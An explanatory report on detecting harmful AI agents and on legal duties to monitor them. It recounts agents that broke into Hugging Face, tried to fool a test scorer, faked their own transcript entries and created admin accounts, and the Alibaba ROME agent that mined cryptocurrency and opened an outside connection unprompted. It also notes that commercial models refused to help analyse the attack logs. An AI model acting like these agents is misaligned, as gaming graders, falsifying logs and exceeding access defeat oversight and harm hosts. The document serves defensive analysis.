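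Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a review of the attack for security chiefs, explains in an article for the training organisation SANS that each probe on its own fell below the threshold for involving a person. Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security signals, and connecting several of them eventually exposed the break-in. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

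Both companies had early signals. Hugging Face acted sooner after its systems connected those signals, but the agents had been inside for about two and a half days by the time it locked them out.

The lockout's effect is also uncertain. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on July 12, and think some outside process probably killed them. But Hugging Face's record includes about 5,000 actions from July 12 and 13, so the lockout did stop agents that were still active. Some of these agents mistook the loss of access for a technical fault and decided to wait.

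The record of 17,613 actions came partly from the agents' logs, which Hugging Face recovered from an outside server the agents had used as a base. The company explains this in a passage quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Nearly 5,000 of the actions came before July 11, when the agents first got into Hugging Face's internal systems, so a company with only its own logs would have had a much shorter history.

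When Hugging Face announced the attack, it could not tell whether the agents used a commercial model or an open one. OpenAI's report says that the name of an OpenAI server turned up in Hugging Face's investigation, but doesn't say when. A server name is a good lead but not proof, because an attacker could plant it. Both companies had found the same stolen credentials, which connected the two investigations.

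### Commercial models that refused to analyse the attack

Hugging Face needed AI to sort through so many actions. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. According to noze, the models were Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. Hugging Face says that the analysis then took hours instead of days and that the stolen credentials in the logs never left its systems.

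The model also helped decode files the agents had disguised. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets the agents had taken. Lee says Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because responders couldn't tell test code left scattered there from rootkits, hidden programs that give an attacker lasting control.

Providers could exempt security teams from these blocks, but they would need to check who is asking. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign got Claude's help by posing as security firms. Approving known teams before an emergency would be safer than deciding during one. Hugging Face advises having a capable open model tested and ready.

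By contrast, OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, and they estimate they used about $400,000 worth in six days. But Sol was also one of the two models used in the attack, where it ran about 5% of the agents. The investigators found that Sol often adopted the attacking agents' point of view, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

### Where the three investigations differ

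OpenAI attributes the attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. It is expanding its monitoring of models' reasoning, and says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this estimate after studying the attack, and it gives no false-positive rate.

OpenAI already had an alert and knew its cause before the decision of June 27, so more alerts would not have fixed that decision either. OpenAI now addresses the problem more directly by expecting staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false positive.

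In the excerpts skybrian posted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face says that a capable human could have found the same weaknesses. But the agents tried far more routes, and thousands of failed attempts hid the one that worked. The company therefore wants detection that quickly connects activity across different systems.

METR and Redwood's investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so their report neither supports nor criticises the June 27 decision. But they found a problem for any owner that relies on its own logs. About 7% of the agents whose transcripts they read had faked some entries, so the transcript recorded one command while the agent ran another. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors use. Wijk and colleagues say the fakes altered transcripts OpenAI had given them,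 although the steps that set up each fake remained visible. All the fakes they found were small tests, but better fakes would have been harder to find.

The accounts also differ on motive. Hugging Face believed that the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer. Hugging Face also wrote of "the agent", when there were about 700. From its position, it could record actions in great detail but could not easily tell how many agents there were or what they wanted.

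### The ROME case at Alibaba

A host's alarm also exposed misbehaving agents at the Chinese company Alibaba, where researchers were training an agent model called ROME. Their paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from their training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

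The researchers first suspected a wrong setting or an outside attacker, but the violations kept returning at irregular times across several training runs. The researchers compared the times of the firewall's alerts with the training records and found that the traffic coincided with periods when the model was using tools and running code. In one case the agent had opened an encrypted connection to an outside server, which could have let somebody bypass the firewall's usual restrictions on incoming traffic. It had also used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency, and nobody had asked it to do either.

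The firewall detected the problem but did not identify an AI agent as the cause. The researchers could trace it to an agent because they had the training records as well as the firewall's alerts. Hugging Face had no comparable records for OpenAI's agents until July 20. *Let It Flow* describes the incident only briefly, so outsiders cannot check how much mining took place or how often the firewall raised false alarms.

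### What a host can measure without reading content

A cloud host can learn a lot about a program from its connections and its use of accounts and processors, without reading the customer's files or messages.

A host can check the addresses that a server contacts against a list of known malicious ones. That would have helped little at Hugging Face, because the agents sent commands and results through ordinary public services, including Hugging Face itself. Comparing a program's activity with its own past is more useful. For example, a program that processes datasets has little reason to start contacting websites for sharing snippets of text. Timing can also help, since few people act as regularly as the machines that the agents had taken over, which checked for new instructions every five seconds.

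An intruder who doesn't know which resources they can access has to try many of them. Each refusal leaves a record, so a program that is suddenly denied access to several kinds of storage deserves attention. Successful access can also be suspicious. The security company Rapid7 suggests watching for data-processing jobs that unexpectedly read stored secrets or contact internal services.

A host records when a program creates an account, issues itself a key or gains new permissions. After the July 19 alert, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. A program can also use an existing account unusually. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises defenders to look for machine accounts that behave like a very fast and tireless person.

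Mining keeps processors busy, so it stands out on a server that is normally idle at night. It is much harder to notice on a training server that is always busy, which may be why ROME was detected through its network traffic rather than its computing load.

Platforms can learn a lot from simple counts. OpenAI's agents mostly wrote their messages in the names of new folders in the software store. By July 20, one part of the store held about 20 million files and folders, of which about 1.2 million were messages or pieces of shared files. Programs were supposed to fetch software from the store, so a count of new folders would have shown that something was wrong even if nobody had read the names.

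The security company Elastic argues that its existing rules already cover much of this behaviour, such as stealing credentials. Elastic sells those rules, but its argument is reasonable because a rule about stolen credentials works whether the thief is a person, a script or an AI agent.

### How layered anomaly detection works

Anomaly detection starts with a record of what is normal for each program or account. A common measure of how unusual today's activity is divides its distance from the average by the standard deviation:

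score = (today's count − average count) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose a data-processing program contacts an average of 12 addresses a day, with a standard deviation of 3. If an intruder uses it to contact 48 more, the total rises by 48 ÷ 3 = 16 standard deviations, far more than chance would explain. For a research agent that averages 200 addresses a day with a standard deviation of 80, the same 48 extra addresses raise the total by only 0.6 standard deviations, which is within normal daily variation. AI agents do varied work, so they are harder to monitor this way than most software. A host can reduce the problem by comparing an agent with others that have the same task.

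Hosts also combine several kinds of detector. One service in Google Cloud's Security Command Center searches logs for suspicious events, such as different services repeatedly refusing an account permission. Another watches programs inside containers, isolated environments for running software, and flags suspicious activity such as a connection that gives an outsider control. A third scans a virtual machine's memory for known mining software from outside the machine, so an intruder who controls the machine cannot simply switch the scanner off. Scanning memory is more intrusive than counting connections, though the scanner looks only for matches with known programs.

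As with spoofing alerts, requiring several detectors to agree reduces false positives, but it also means that the host misses more intruders. Suppose a host runs 1,000,000 jobs, of which intruders have taken over 100, and its detectors make independent errors (the rates here are invented):

- **Unusual destination:** flags 80% of hijacked jobs and 2% of normal ones
- **Many permission failures:** flags 60% and 1%
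- **New credential:** flags 30% and 0.5%

| Signals needed for an alert | Hijacked jobs found | False positives | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual destination | 80 | 19,998 | 0.4% |
| Destination and permission failures | 48 | 200 | 19% |
| All three | 14 | 1 | 94% |

A host that waits for all three signals can trust its alerts but misses 86 of the 100 hijacked jobs. It would do better to vary its response, for example by recording more detail after one signal, alerting an analyst after two and pausing the job after three. In practice the false positives would overlap more than in this example, since a faulty software update can make thousands of honest jobs contact new addresses and fail permission checks at the same time.

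### Checking code before it does harm

A code hub stores software projects and lets outsiders propose changes to them. Here the content is usually what matters, and anyone can read it if the project is public.

*When an AI agent came knocking* (sysdesign-wiki, 2026) describes how the software company Datadog uses language models to review proposed code changes. The system picks out security-relevant activity on GitHub, the largest code hub, and has a model classify each change and explain the classification. It handles about 10,000 proposed changes a week. When an AI agent submitted malicious changes to Datadog's public projects, the system raised its first alert within a few seconds.

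The system judged the code itself, so Datadog did not need to know that an agent had written it. But Datadog ran the check on its own projects, so it would not have noticed the same agent trying other companies' code. GitHub could have compared changes across all of those projects. At 10,000 changes a week, a false positive rate of 1% would mean about 100 false alerts. A large security team could handle that many, but a volunteer who maintains a free project could not.

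### How websites tell agents from people

Agents that sign their requests are easy to recognise. To detect other agents, a website has to look for indirect signs. It can check whether a visitor's IP address belongs to a data centre, as Hugging Face apparently did when it turned away some of the agents on July 10. It can also check whether the browser's details are consistent. If a browser identifies its device as an iPhone but reports a server's graphics hardware, the identification is probably false. The website can record mouse movements and scrolling, as well as the typing rhythm that shops use to detect fraud. If these checks are inconclusive, it can set the visitor a puzzle.

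In *FP-Inconsistent*, Venugopalan and colleagues (2024) measured how often such checks fail. They obtained traffic from 20 services that sell supposedly undetectable bots and sent it to a website protected by two commercial detectors. Across half a million requests, the bots got past one detector 53% of the time and the other 45%. Adding rules that looked for contradictions in the browser's details cut those rates by nearly half. These services specialise in evasion, so ordinary bots are probably easier to catch.

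CAPTCHA puzzles are less effective at detecting bots than they appear. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles and colleagues, 2023) found that people solved distorted-text puzzles correctly 50 to 84% of the time. Published programs had solved them with nearly 100% accuracy, and faster than people did.

Neither study measured today's AI agents, which can be harder to detect. Some work inside the owner's own browser, with the owner's IP address and saved logins. The website then has little evidence besides the rhythm of clicks and typing, which an agent can vary. If the website shows a CAPTCHA, the owner can solve it.

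False positives also limit what a website can do. Suppose agents make 10,000 of a site's 1,000,000 visits. A detector that catches half of those and wrongly flags 1% of human visits would flag 5,000 agent visits and 9,900 human ones. If the site blocked every flagged visit, about two-thirds of the blocked visits would be human. Limiting how fast flagged visitors can make requests would do less harm, because most people would never notice.

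For many purposes a website doesn't need to know whether a visitor is human. A shop, for example, can watch directly for somebody testing stolen cards. Hugging Face's checks identified some of the agents as bots on July 10, but the agents still found workarounds and broke in the next day.

### Decoys and missing measurements

Lee recommends that companies plant fake credentials and systems, because honest users have no reason to touch them and agents struggle to tell them from real ones. OpenAI is adding such tripwires. They work best against agents that try many credentials. If 10 of the 100 credentials on a system are fake, an intruder who tries 20 at random has about a 90% chance of using a fake one. A careful intruder who tries only two has about a 19% chance.

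Researchers have also used decoys to look for AI attackers. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, set up deliberately vulnerable servers containing hidden instructions that a language model might follow but an ordinary script would ignore. They also timed the replies, since a model can respond faster than a person. Over several months they recorded more than 8 million attack attempts, of which only eight appeared to come from AI agents. Agents have become far more capable since then, so the count is weak evidence of how common AI attackers are now. It also leaves out any agent that ignored the hidden instructions.

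Nobody has a reliable figure for how many attacks AI agents carry out or what share of them defenders detect. Agents capable of sustained attacks are new, and researchers know little about which traces distinguish them from human attackers or ordinary scripts. As with market abuse, a rise in reported attacks might therefore only reflect better detection.

The Hugging Face records would be a useful test for new detectors if the companies shared enough of them, but a good score could be misleading. In the transcripts, the agents try to fool an automated scorer but show little sign of trying to deceive human investigators. An agent that was trying to deceive investigators would probably leave fewer traces.

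## Combining evidence from several platforms

An agent that leaves faint traces at several companies can look harmless to each of them. Suppose an agent trades through a broker, pays through a card network and runs on a rented server. Before anyone notices anything, the odds that it is harmful are 1 to 10,000. Then the broker sees unusual orders, the card network sees payments to unfamiliar shops, and the cloud host sees connections to new addresses. Each finding is 20 times likelier if the agent is harmful, so each one multiplies the odds by 20:

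| Findings combined | Odds that the agent is harmful | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20 to 10,000 | 0.2% |
| Two | 400 to 10,000 | 3.8% |
| Three | 8,000 to 10,000 | 44% |

No company would suspend a customer over a 0.2% chance, but 44% justifies an immediate investigation.

A clean result lowers the odds that an agent is harmful. If each company's check flags 40% of harmful agents and 2% of harmless ones, a clean result multiplies those odds by 60% ÷ 98%, or about 0.6. Two alerts and a clean result therefore give a 2.4% probability that the agent is harmful, compared with 3.8% for two alerts alone.

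Multiplying the odds like this is valid only if the three checks make independent errors. Suppose a faulty software update makes one harmless agent in 1,000 trade oddly, pay unfamiliar shops and contact new addresses, all on the same day. Each check still flags 2% of harmless agents overall, but the share that trigger all three rises from 0.0008% to about 0.1%. A harmful agent is then only about 64 times as likely as a harmless one to trigger all three, instead of 8,000 times, and the probability that an agent with three alerts is harmful drops from 44% to 0.6%. Harmful agents may also trigger the alerts together, which raises that probability, but only to about 4% even if every harmful agent that triggers one alert triggers all three.

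Alerts from several companies are weaker combined evidence when they rely on the same information. In the extreme case, three companies buy the same list of suspicious internet addresses, and three alerts based on that list count as only one piece of evidence.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The largest test of pooling is the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), the database of US share and options orders. It was a response to the flash crash, which took investigators almost five months to reconstruct. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), regulators could already request trading records from brokers, but the standard request system covered only completed trades. Orders were held in several databases, and combining them was slow and prone to error. In 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges and FINRA to build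 a single database. They reported that it was complete in July 2024.

The CAT follows each order from firm to firm. A broker reports a customer's order under its own number. When the broker sends the order to an exchange, both sides' records contain matching numbers, which the CAT uses to join them. The CAT gives the whole sequence one ID, from the original order through any changes to the final trade or cancellation. A second code, the CCID, links a customer's orders across accounts and brokers.

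If the 400 agents in the earlier example had spread their sales over four exchanges, regulators could use the CAT to add the 20% on each exchange back up to 80%. They could also link the orders of a spoofer who used several brokers. But the CCID identifies a customer, so it mixes an owner's trades with their agent's. The CAT also leaves out futures, including the E-mini contracts that were central to the flash crash.

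The CAT is also too slow to stop anything. In March 2026 the SEC allowed it to deliver raw data two trading days after a trade instead of one, and linked data after six days instead of five. CAT LLC (2026), the company through which the exchanges and FINRA run the database, estimated the savings at $1.5 to $2 million a year.

The CAT has proved useful for investigations. In 2022 the SEC charged two people over a scheme that made at least $47 million in illegal profits, after its staff used CAT data to find that one of them had repeatedly traded ahead of large orders from the other's employer. CAT LLC cites this case in defence of the database but does not say how many similar cases there have been.

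In 2016 the SEC expected the CAT to receive 58 billion records a day and cost about $56 million a year to run. In early 2026 it received an average of 788 billion a day. The original 2025 budget was $249 million, but cuts have since reduced the budget to $147 million for 2026. At the early 2026 volume, that is about 74 cents per million records over 252 trading days. The total cost is therefore high mostly because there are so many records, and agents that constantly revise their orders would add more.

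### Disputes over names and costs

The 2016 plan for the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) required brokers to report customers' names, addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. Critics feared that hackers would steal this data or that the government would search it without a warrant. The head of the American Securities Association, a trade group, called the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*).

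The SEC stopped requiring social security numbers and birth dates in 2020, and the names and addresses of US individuals in 2025. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent and let the exchanges delete the personal data they already had. An investigator who finds suspicious trades must now ask the broker for the customer's name.

The SEC kept the CCID, and most brokers seem to have wanted that, partly because regulators would otherwise send them many more requests for records. The same compromise looks sensible for AI agents. A shared database can link activity under a code, while the company that already knows the customer keeps the name. But the code is not fully anonymous, because somebody who knew about a few of a customer's trades might be able to find the rest.

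Most of the litigation has been about who pays for the CAT. In 2023 the SEC approved a funding model that let the exchanges pass all CAT costs on to brokers. The American Securities Association and the trading firm Citadel Securities sued, and in July 2025 an appeals court rejected the model as arbitrary but left the database in place, as Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025) recounts. The SEC replaced it with a two-year model that splits the CAT's cost for each trade evenly among the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. That model also faces a court challenge. A separate class action accuses the SEC of illegally collecting investors' private information, and the court put it on hold until July 2026 while the SEC reconsidered the CAT.

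On November 20, 2026, the SEC proposed to take over the CAT and fund it with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would keep reporting much the same data. The public can comment until January 25, 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), so the CAT's future ownership and funding remain unsettled. CAT LLC had warned in June that the SEC could not simply assume ownership. It also pointed out that the exchanges and FINRA had lent the project $915 million, most of which is still owed.

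The proposal would also require firms to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official US time. Accurate clocks matter in any joint record because evidence of spoofing depends on the order of events. If one firm's clock is 50 milliseconds fast and another's is 50 milliseconds slow, their records can't show which of two events less than 100 milliseconds apart came first.

### Groups that share warnings

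The CAT collects every order, whether or not anyone suspects the trader. Other arrangements share much less, and usually only after someone has noticed a problem.

US exchanges founded the Intermarket Surveillance Group in the early 1980s, and exchanges from many other countries have since joined. If an options exchange sees large bets on a company just before a takeover, it can ask a stock exchange for records of who was buying the shares. Staff handle these requests confidentially, so the group is better suited to investigations than to emergencies. In 2024, when the SEC approved funds that hold bitcoin, it relied partly on the listing exchanges' ability to obtain trading records from the CME through the group. Outsiders can't easily judge the group's results because any case that follows usually appears under the name of an exchange or regulator.

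FS-ISAC, the financial sector's centre for sharing information on cyberattacks, dates from 1999. Its members share signs of attack, anonymously if they wish, including the addresses of phishing websites and the digital fingerprints of malicious files. Automated feeds can deliver these within minutes, and the recipient's software can immediately block the websites and files. In September 2012, when attackers were flooding US banks' websites with traffic, FS-ISAC raised its threat level to "high" and banks exchanged details of the attacks. How much damage this prevented is unknown. Attackers can quickly switch to a new address, so much of the information soon goes out of date.

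AI companies have a newer and less transparent arrangement. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of their models. It has published little about what they share or how quickly. OpenAI's tip to Anthropic about the Kenyan political posts shows that sharing between AI companies can work, whether or not it went through the Forum.

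Sharing warnings takes less effort than sharing full records and reveals less about honest customers, but it does not help when no single company has enough evidence to issue a warning. In the opening example, each company's suspicion was only 0.2%. To reach 44%, the companies would have to compare minor alerts that none of them would normally share.

### A joint record for agents

Reid and colleagues propose a shared log of signed entries. If every entry included the agent's identifier, investigators could use the log to join records from different companies and make this kind of comparison. Such a log might have spared Hugging Face several days of not knowing whose agents had attacked it.

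Sharif (2026), in *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)*, proposed a detailed format for such records in April. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF. It has a single author and no official standing, and this version expired in October. Each event in the AEBA format includes:

- the agent's identifier and that of the system running it
- the time and a sequence number
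- the type of action, such as calling a tool
- the details, such as a payment's amount and recipient
- a hash of the agent's previous event

Either the agent or the system that runs it then signs the event. Having the system sign is safer, since some of OpenAI's agents faked entries in their own transcripts.

The hash makes it harder to change the record afterwards. Suppose event 14,823 is a payment. Event 14,824 then contains:

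previous hash = SHA-256(event 14,823)

Any change to the payment record changes its SHA-256 hash, which then no longer matches the one in event 14,824. If somebody deletes the payment, the sequence numbers have a gap. A dishonest owner who holds the signing key could still rewrite the payment and every later event, and sign them all again. To limit this, the owner's system can send its latest hash to other companies, for example every minute. The owner can then rewrite only the last minute of events without being caught.

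A chain of hashes cannot reveal an action that the agent's system never recorded. Pooling records from several platforms helps, because a payment network may have a record of a payment that is missing from the agent's log. However, AEBA's timestamps are in whole seconds, and its sequence numbers only show the order of one agent's events, so if two agents act within the same second, their logs can't show which acted first.

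AEBA also describes software that looks for abnormal behaviour by comparing each agent with its own past 24 hours, its past 90 days and a group of similar agents. The 90-day comparison is meant to catch an attacker who changes the agent's behaviour gradually. In Sharif's example, a shopping agent usually makes payments of around $40. Planted instructions then cause it to attempt 15 payments of $5,000 to a new recipient within 30 seconds.

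A single company could easily spot that, and a spending limit would stop it. A shared format would be more useful if the 15 payments went through 15 different services. Sharif concedes that the method cannot detect an agent that has been harmful all along, because its behaviour never departs from its normal pattern.

### Comparing lists without revealing them

Companies may not want to put their suspicions in a shared log, since most of the customers they flag are innocent. They could instead hash the customers' identifiers and compare the hashes. But this gives customers very little protection if the identifiers are easy to guess. There are only a billion possible nine-digit social security numbers, and an ordinary computer can hash all of them in minutes and match each hash to its number.

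Private set intersection, a cryptographic method for finding the entries that two lists have in common, is much safer. Suppose an exchange wants to know which of its suspects a bank also suspects:

1. The exchange converts each suspect's identifier into a number *h*, raises it to a secret power *a*, and sends the result, *h*ᵃ, to the bank.
2. The bank raises each number to its own secret power *b* and returns the results, *h*ᵃᵇ, in the same order.
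3. The bank converts its own suspects' identifiers in the same way, raises them to the power *b* and sends them. The exchange raises these to the power *a*.
4. The exchange looks for matches. An agent on both lists produces the same number, because (*h*ᵃ)ᵇ = (*h*ᵇ)ᵃ.

The companies keep only the remainder after dividing each result by a very large prime number. This makes it infeasible to work backwards to the secret powers.

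The earlier detector flagged 5,099 of 1,000,000 agents, 99 of them correctly. If the exchange and the bank each run a detector this accurate on the same agents, and the two detectors' errors are independent, about 123 agents appear on both lists, of which 98 are harmful. The exchange learns which agents are on both lists and how long the bank's list is, but not the identities of the bank's other 4,976 suspects.

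The method reveals that the bank suspects the 123, about 25 of whom are innocent. A dishonest exchange could also submit its entire customer list to find out which customers the bank suspects, so the bank needs to limit how many identifiers it will compare. The method finds only exact matches, so an agent's records will never match if it uses an unrelated pseudonym at each company.

Privacy also makes errors harder to judge. The exchange learns that the bank suspects an agent but not why, so it can't tell whether they both relied on the same evidence.

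### How one mistake can spread

Suppose the broker in the opening example flags a harmless agent and tells the card network and the cloud host. Both block the agent solely because of the broker's alert and report the block, so there are now three reports against the agent. Anyone who treats them as independent will raise the probability of harm from 0.2% to 44%, although the two later reports add no new evidence.

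Companies can avoid counting the same observation twice if they share what they observed, such as "48 new addresses on Tuesday", and who observed it. Recipients can't tell from a label such as "malicious" whether two reports are based on the same observation.

If every platform blocked any agent that one platform had flagged, about 500 harmless agents would lose access everywhere for each harmful one. A platform that receives an alert from another company should instead check its own records.

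AEBA requires confirmation of misbehaviour before a central registry revokes an agent's identifier, but revocation also removes the identifiers of all the agent's sub-agents. Platforms may rely on a saved copy of the registry's decisions for up to 24 hours in critical uses and seven days in others. A platform could therefore take up to a week to lock out a dangerous agent after the registry revoked its identifier, or to readmit an agent after the registry corrected a mistake.

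Card companies already share a blacklist, Mastercard's MATCH list, which names merchants whose accounts acquirers have closed for reasons such as too much fraud. Other acquirers check it before they accept a new merchant. An entry lasts five years. A shop listed by mistake may find that no acquirer will accept it, and usually only the acquirer that listed it can have the entry removed early. Shared alerts about AI agents should expire much sooner, and a company that withdraws an alert should have to tell everyone who received it.

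## Who should be required to watch, and with what limits

Companies can share an alert about an AI agent only after one of them raises it. The law requires some operators to look for misconduct and lets others decide whether to. Legislators wrote most of these duties before AI agents existed.

### What operators already have to do

| Operator | What triggers the duty | Who receives reports | Penalty for failing | Does it reach AI agents? |
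|---|---|---|---|---|
| US stock exchanges | A member firm breaks securities law or the exchange's rules | The exchange disciplines members itself and refers other cases to the SEC | The SEC can fine or restrict the exchange, or revoke its registration | Yes, through the member firm that sent the order |
| EU trading venues, under the Market Abuse Regulation | An order, trade or cancellation could constitute manipulation or insider dealing | The national regulator, without delay | A fine, whose legal maximum must be at least €2.5 million or 2% of turnover | Yes, whatever software chose the order |
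| US banks | The bank suspects that a transaction, usually of $5,000 or more, involves a crime | FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit, usually within 30 days | Fines and criminal prosecution | Yes, if the payment looks criminal, but not if an agent bought the wrong thing |
| US cloud hosts, under a 2024 proposal | A foreign customer opens an account or trains a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks | The Department of Commerce | Civil and criminal penalties | Not in force, and concerned with who the customer is, not what an agent does |
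| Large AI developers, under a 2025 California law | A critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model that injures somebody | The state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation | Only in extreme cases |

The EU's AI Act also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. But neither law requires a provider to report an ordinary customer whose agent commits fraud. US law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material they find, but it has no similar rule for hacking or scams. The misuse reports that Anthropic and OpenAI publish are largely voluntary.

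### The cloud proposal of 2024

The proposal would have made US cloud hosts verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks do, according to the official notice on Justia (2024). Hosts would also have had to report a foreign customer's large AI training run if they knew, or had good reason to suspect, that the model could help with cyberattacks. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that deliberately ignoring the signs would have counted as knowledge. The government could have forced a host to close a dangerous customer's account, according to Lawfare.

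The rule seems to have stalled. It rested on two executive orders. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the one behind the training reports. The one behind the identity checks relies on a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, which a Federal Register notice (2026) extended in March. A database entry on the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* lists it as proposed but not enacted. The entry's text dates from March 2025, but no final rule or formal withdrawal appears to have followed.

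A different rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It comes from the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (which shares the initials BIS with the central bankers' organisation). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives in a technical unit, is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Before the rule, US export controls had not stopped data centres from offering such access, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

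This gives data centres a strong reason to find out where their largest customers are based. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes going further, with audited reports twice a year on how much computing each customer has used:

compute used = peak speed per chip × share of that speed used × active seconds × number of chips

Hosts would probably have to compare these reports, because a customer could split its work among several of them.

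These measures would do little about harmful agents. An agent needs little computing power to empty a bank account. The agents that broke into Hugging Face could have started and finished between two reports, and a check on foreign customers would not have covered OpenAI, an American company.

### Why operators might need a legal duty

The case for requiring operators to watch AI agents has three premises: operators can see the harm, they can act on it cheaply, and they will do too little unless required to, because most of the benefit goes to other people.

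Operators can see only some of the harm that agents do. An exchange can add up the orders of 400 sellers, but a payment network cannot tell whether an agent bought headphones or a coffee machine. A law requiring operators to prevent all harm by agents would punish some of them for missing harm that their records could not show. A workable law would specify both the harm and the records that an operator must check.

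Whether monitoring is worth its cost also depends on the harm. The detector in the earlier calculation produced 5,099 alerts, which took about 2,550 hours to review. At $60 an hour, that is $153,000, or about $1,550 for each of the 99 harmful agents it found. This is cheap if a typical harmful agent manipulates share prices, but a poor use of money if it posts spam. A small marketplace would also have to pay to build the detector.

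An exchange can have a financial reason not to pay for surveillance. Suppose surveillance costs it $2 million a year and prevents $10 million of losses, but only 15% of those losses would have fallen on the exchange. The exchange would spend $2 million to save itself $1.5 million, although investors as a whole would gain. It also earns fees on a manipulator's trades, as the CME did on Sarao's.

In 2013 the SEC fined the Chicago Board Options Exchange $6 million for failing to police a member firm's abusive short selling. The exchange had also helped the firm prepare its defence to the SEC. This was the first time the SEC had fined an exchange over its work as a regulator, though it had censured exchanges before. The rarity of such fines could mean that exchanges rarely fail in this way or that the SEC rarely finds out.

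Exchanges have some reason to watch even without a legal duty, since investors avoid markets they think are rigged. Card issuers have a stronger reason, because they usually refund customers for fraud and so save their own money by stopping it. Making an operator pay for certain losses can therefore work as well as ordering it to watch, if someone can measure those losses. Measuring them is feasible for a fraudulent payment but much harder when thousands of agents together moved a share price.

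### What banks did when they had to report

Even if all three premises hold, a badly designed duty can fail. Suppose a bank spends $200 on each suspicious activity report, and expects a $1 million penalty if it fails to report a real crime. Reporting is worthwhile for the bank whenever:

probability of a crime × $1,000,000 > $200

That is any probability above one in 5,000. US law generally protects banks from lawsuits over these reports, so reporting an innocent customer costs the bank almost nothing extra.

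US financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. The 19 banks surveyed by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 reports. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to an inquiry from law enforcement. The banks want lighter rules, and investigators also search the reports without telling the banks, so 4% understates how useful the reports are. Still, most of the reports probably did not need to be filed.

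In the economist Előd Takáts's model of money-laundering enforcement, higher fines lead banks to report transactions that are less suspicious, which makes it harder for the authorities to pick out the serious ones. He called this "crying wolf" and suggested lower fines and a fee for each report.

A large number of reports does not prove that banks are monitoring transactions. TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 and agreed to pay about $3 billion after leaving $18.3 trillion of transactions unmonitored over six years.

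If operators faced a large fine for every harmful agent they missed, they would probably send the regulator all 5,099 alerts, 98% of them wrong. It would be better for the regulator to require reasonable checks, test them with simulated misconduct, and tell operators which of their reports were useful.

### Whether owners or developers should answer instead

An owner chooses the agent, sets its limits and keeps its profits, so there is a good case for making the owner pay for the harm it causes. Under strict liability, the owner would pay even if they had not been careless. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) call strict liability an open legal question and warn that owners may avoid using agents if they cannot manage or insure the risk.

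Strict liability also works badly when many agents cause harm together, as the 400 sellers did. Charging each owner 1/400 of the losses would encourage some caution, but the owners still would not know how many others were about to sell. Robinhood's customers also could not pay for a large market disruption.

A developer can fix a fault once for all its customers. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard", which would require developers to build in safeguards such as asking for confirmation. For agents that run for weeks, developers would also need runtime checks and logs that show when the agent drifted from its task. A court can more easily check whether a confirmation step existed than judge whether a model's output was reasonable.

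California is testing part of this idea in court. On November 16, 2026, it sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. If California wins, developers could be required to watch their own tests even if no new law is passed. But suing a developer does little about an open model that a criminal has modified.

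Dividing the duty is more convincing. *Delegation Rights* (2026) would give responsibility to whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control a risk. Under that principle, the agent's owner would set limits and respond to warnings, the developer would fix faults that recur across customers, and the exchange would slow trading when many individually harmless orders would be dangerous together.

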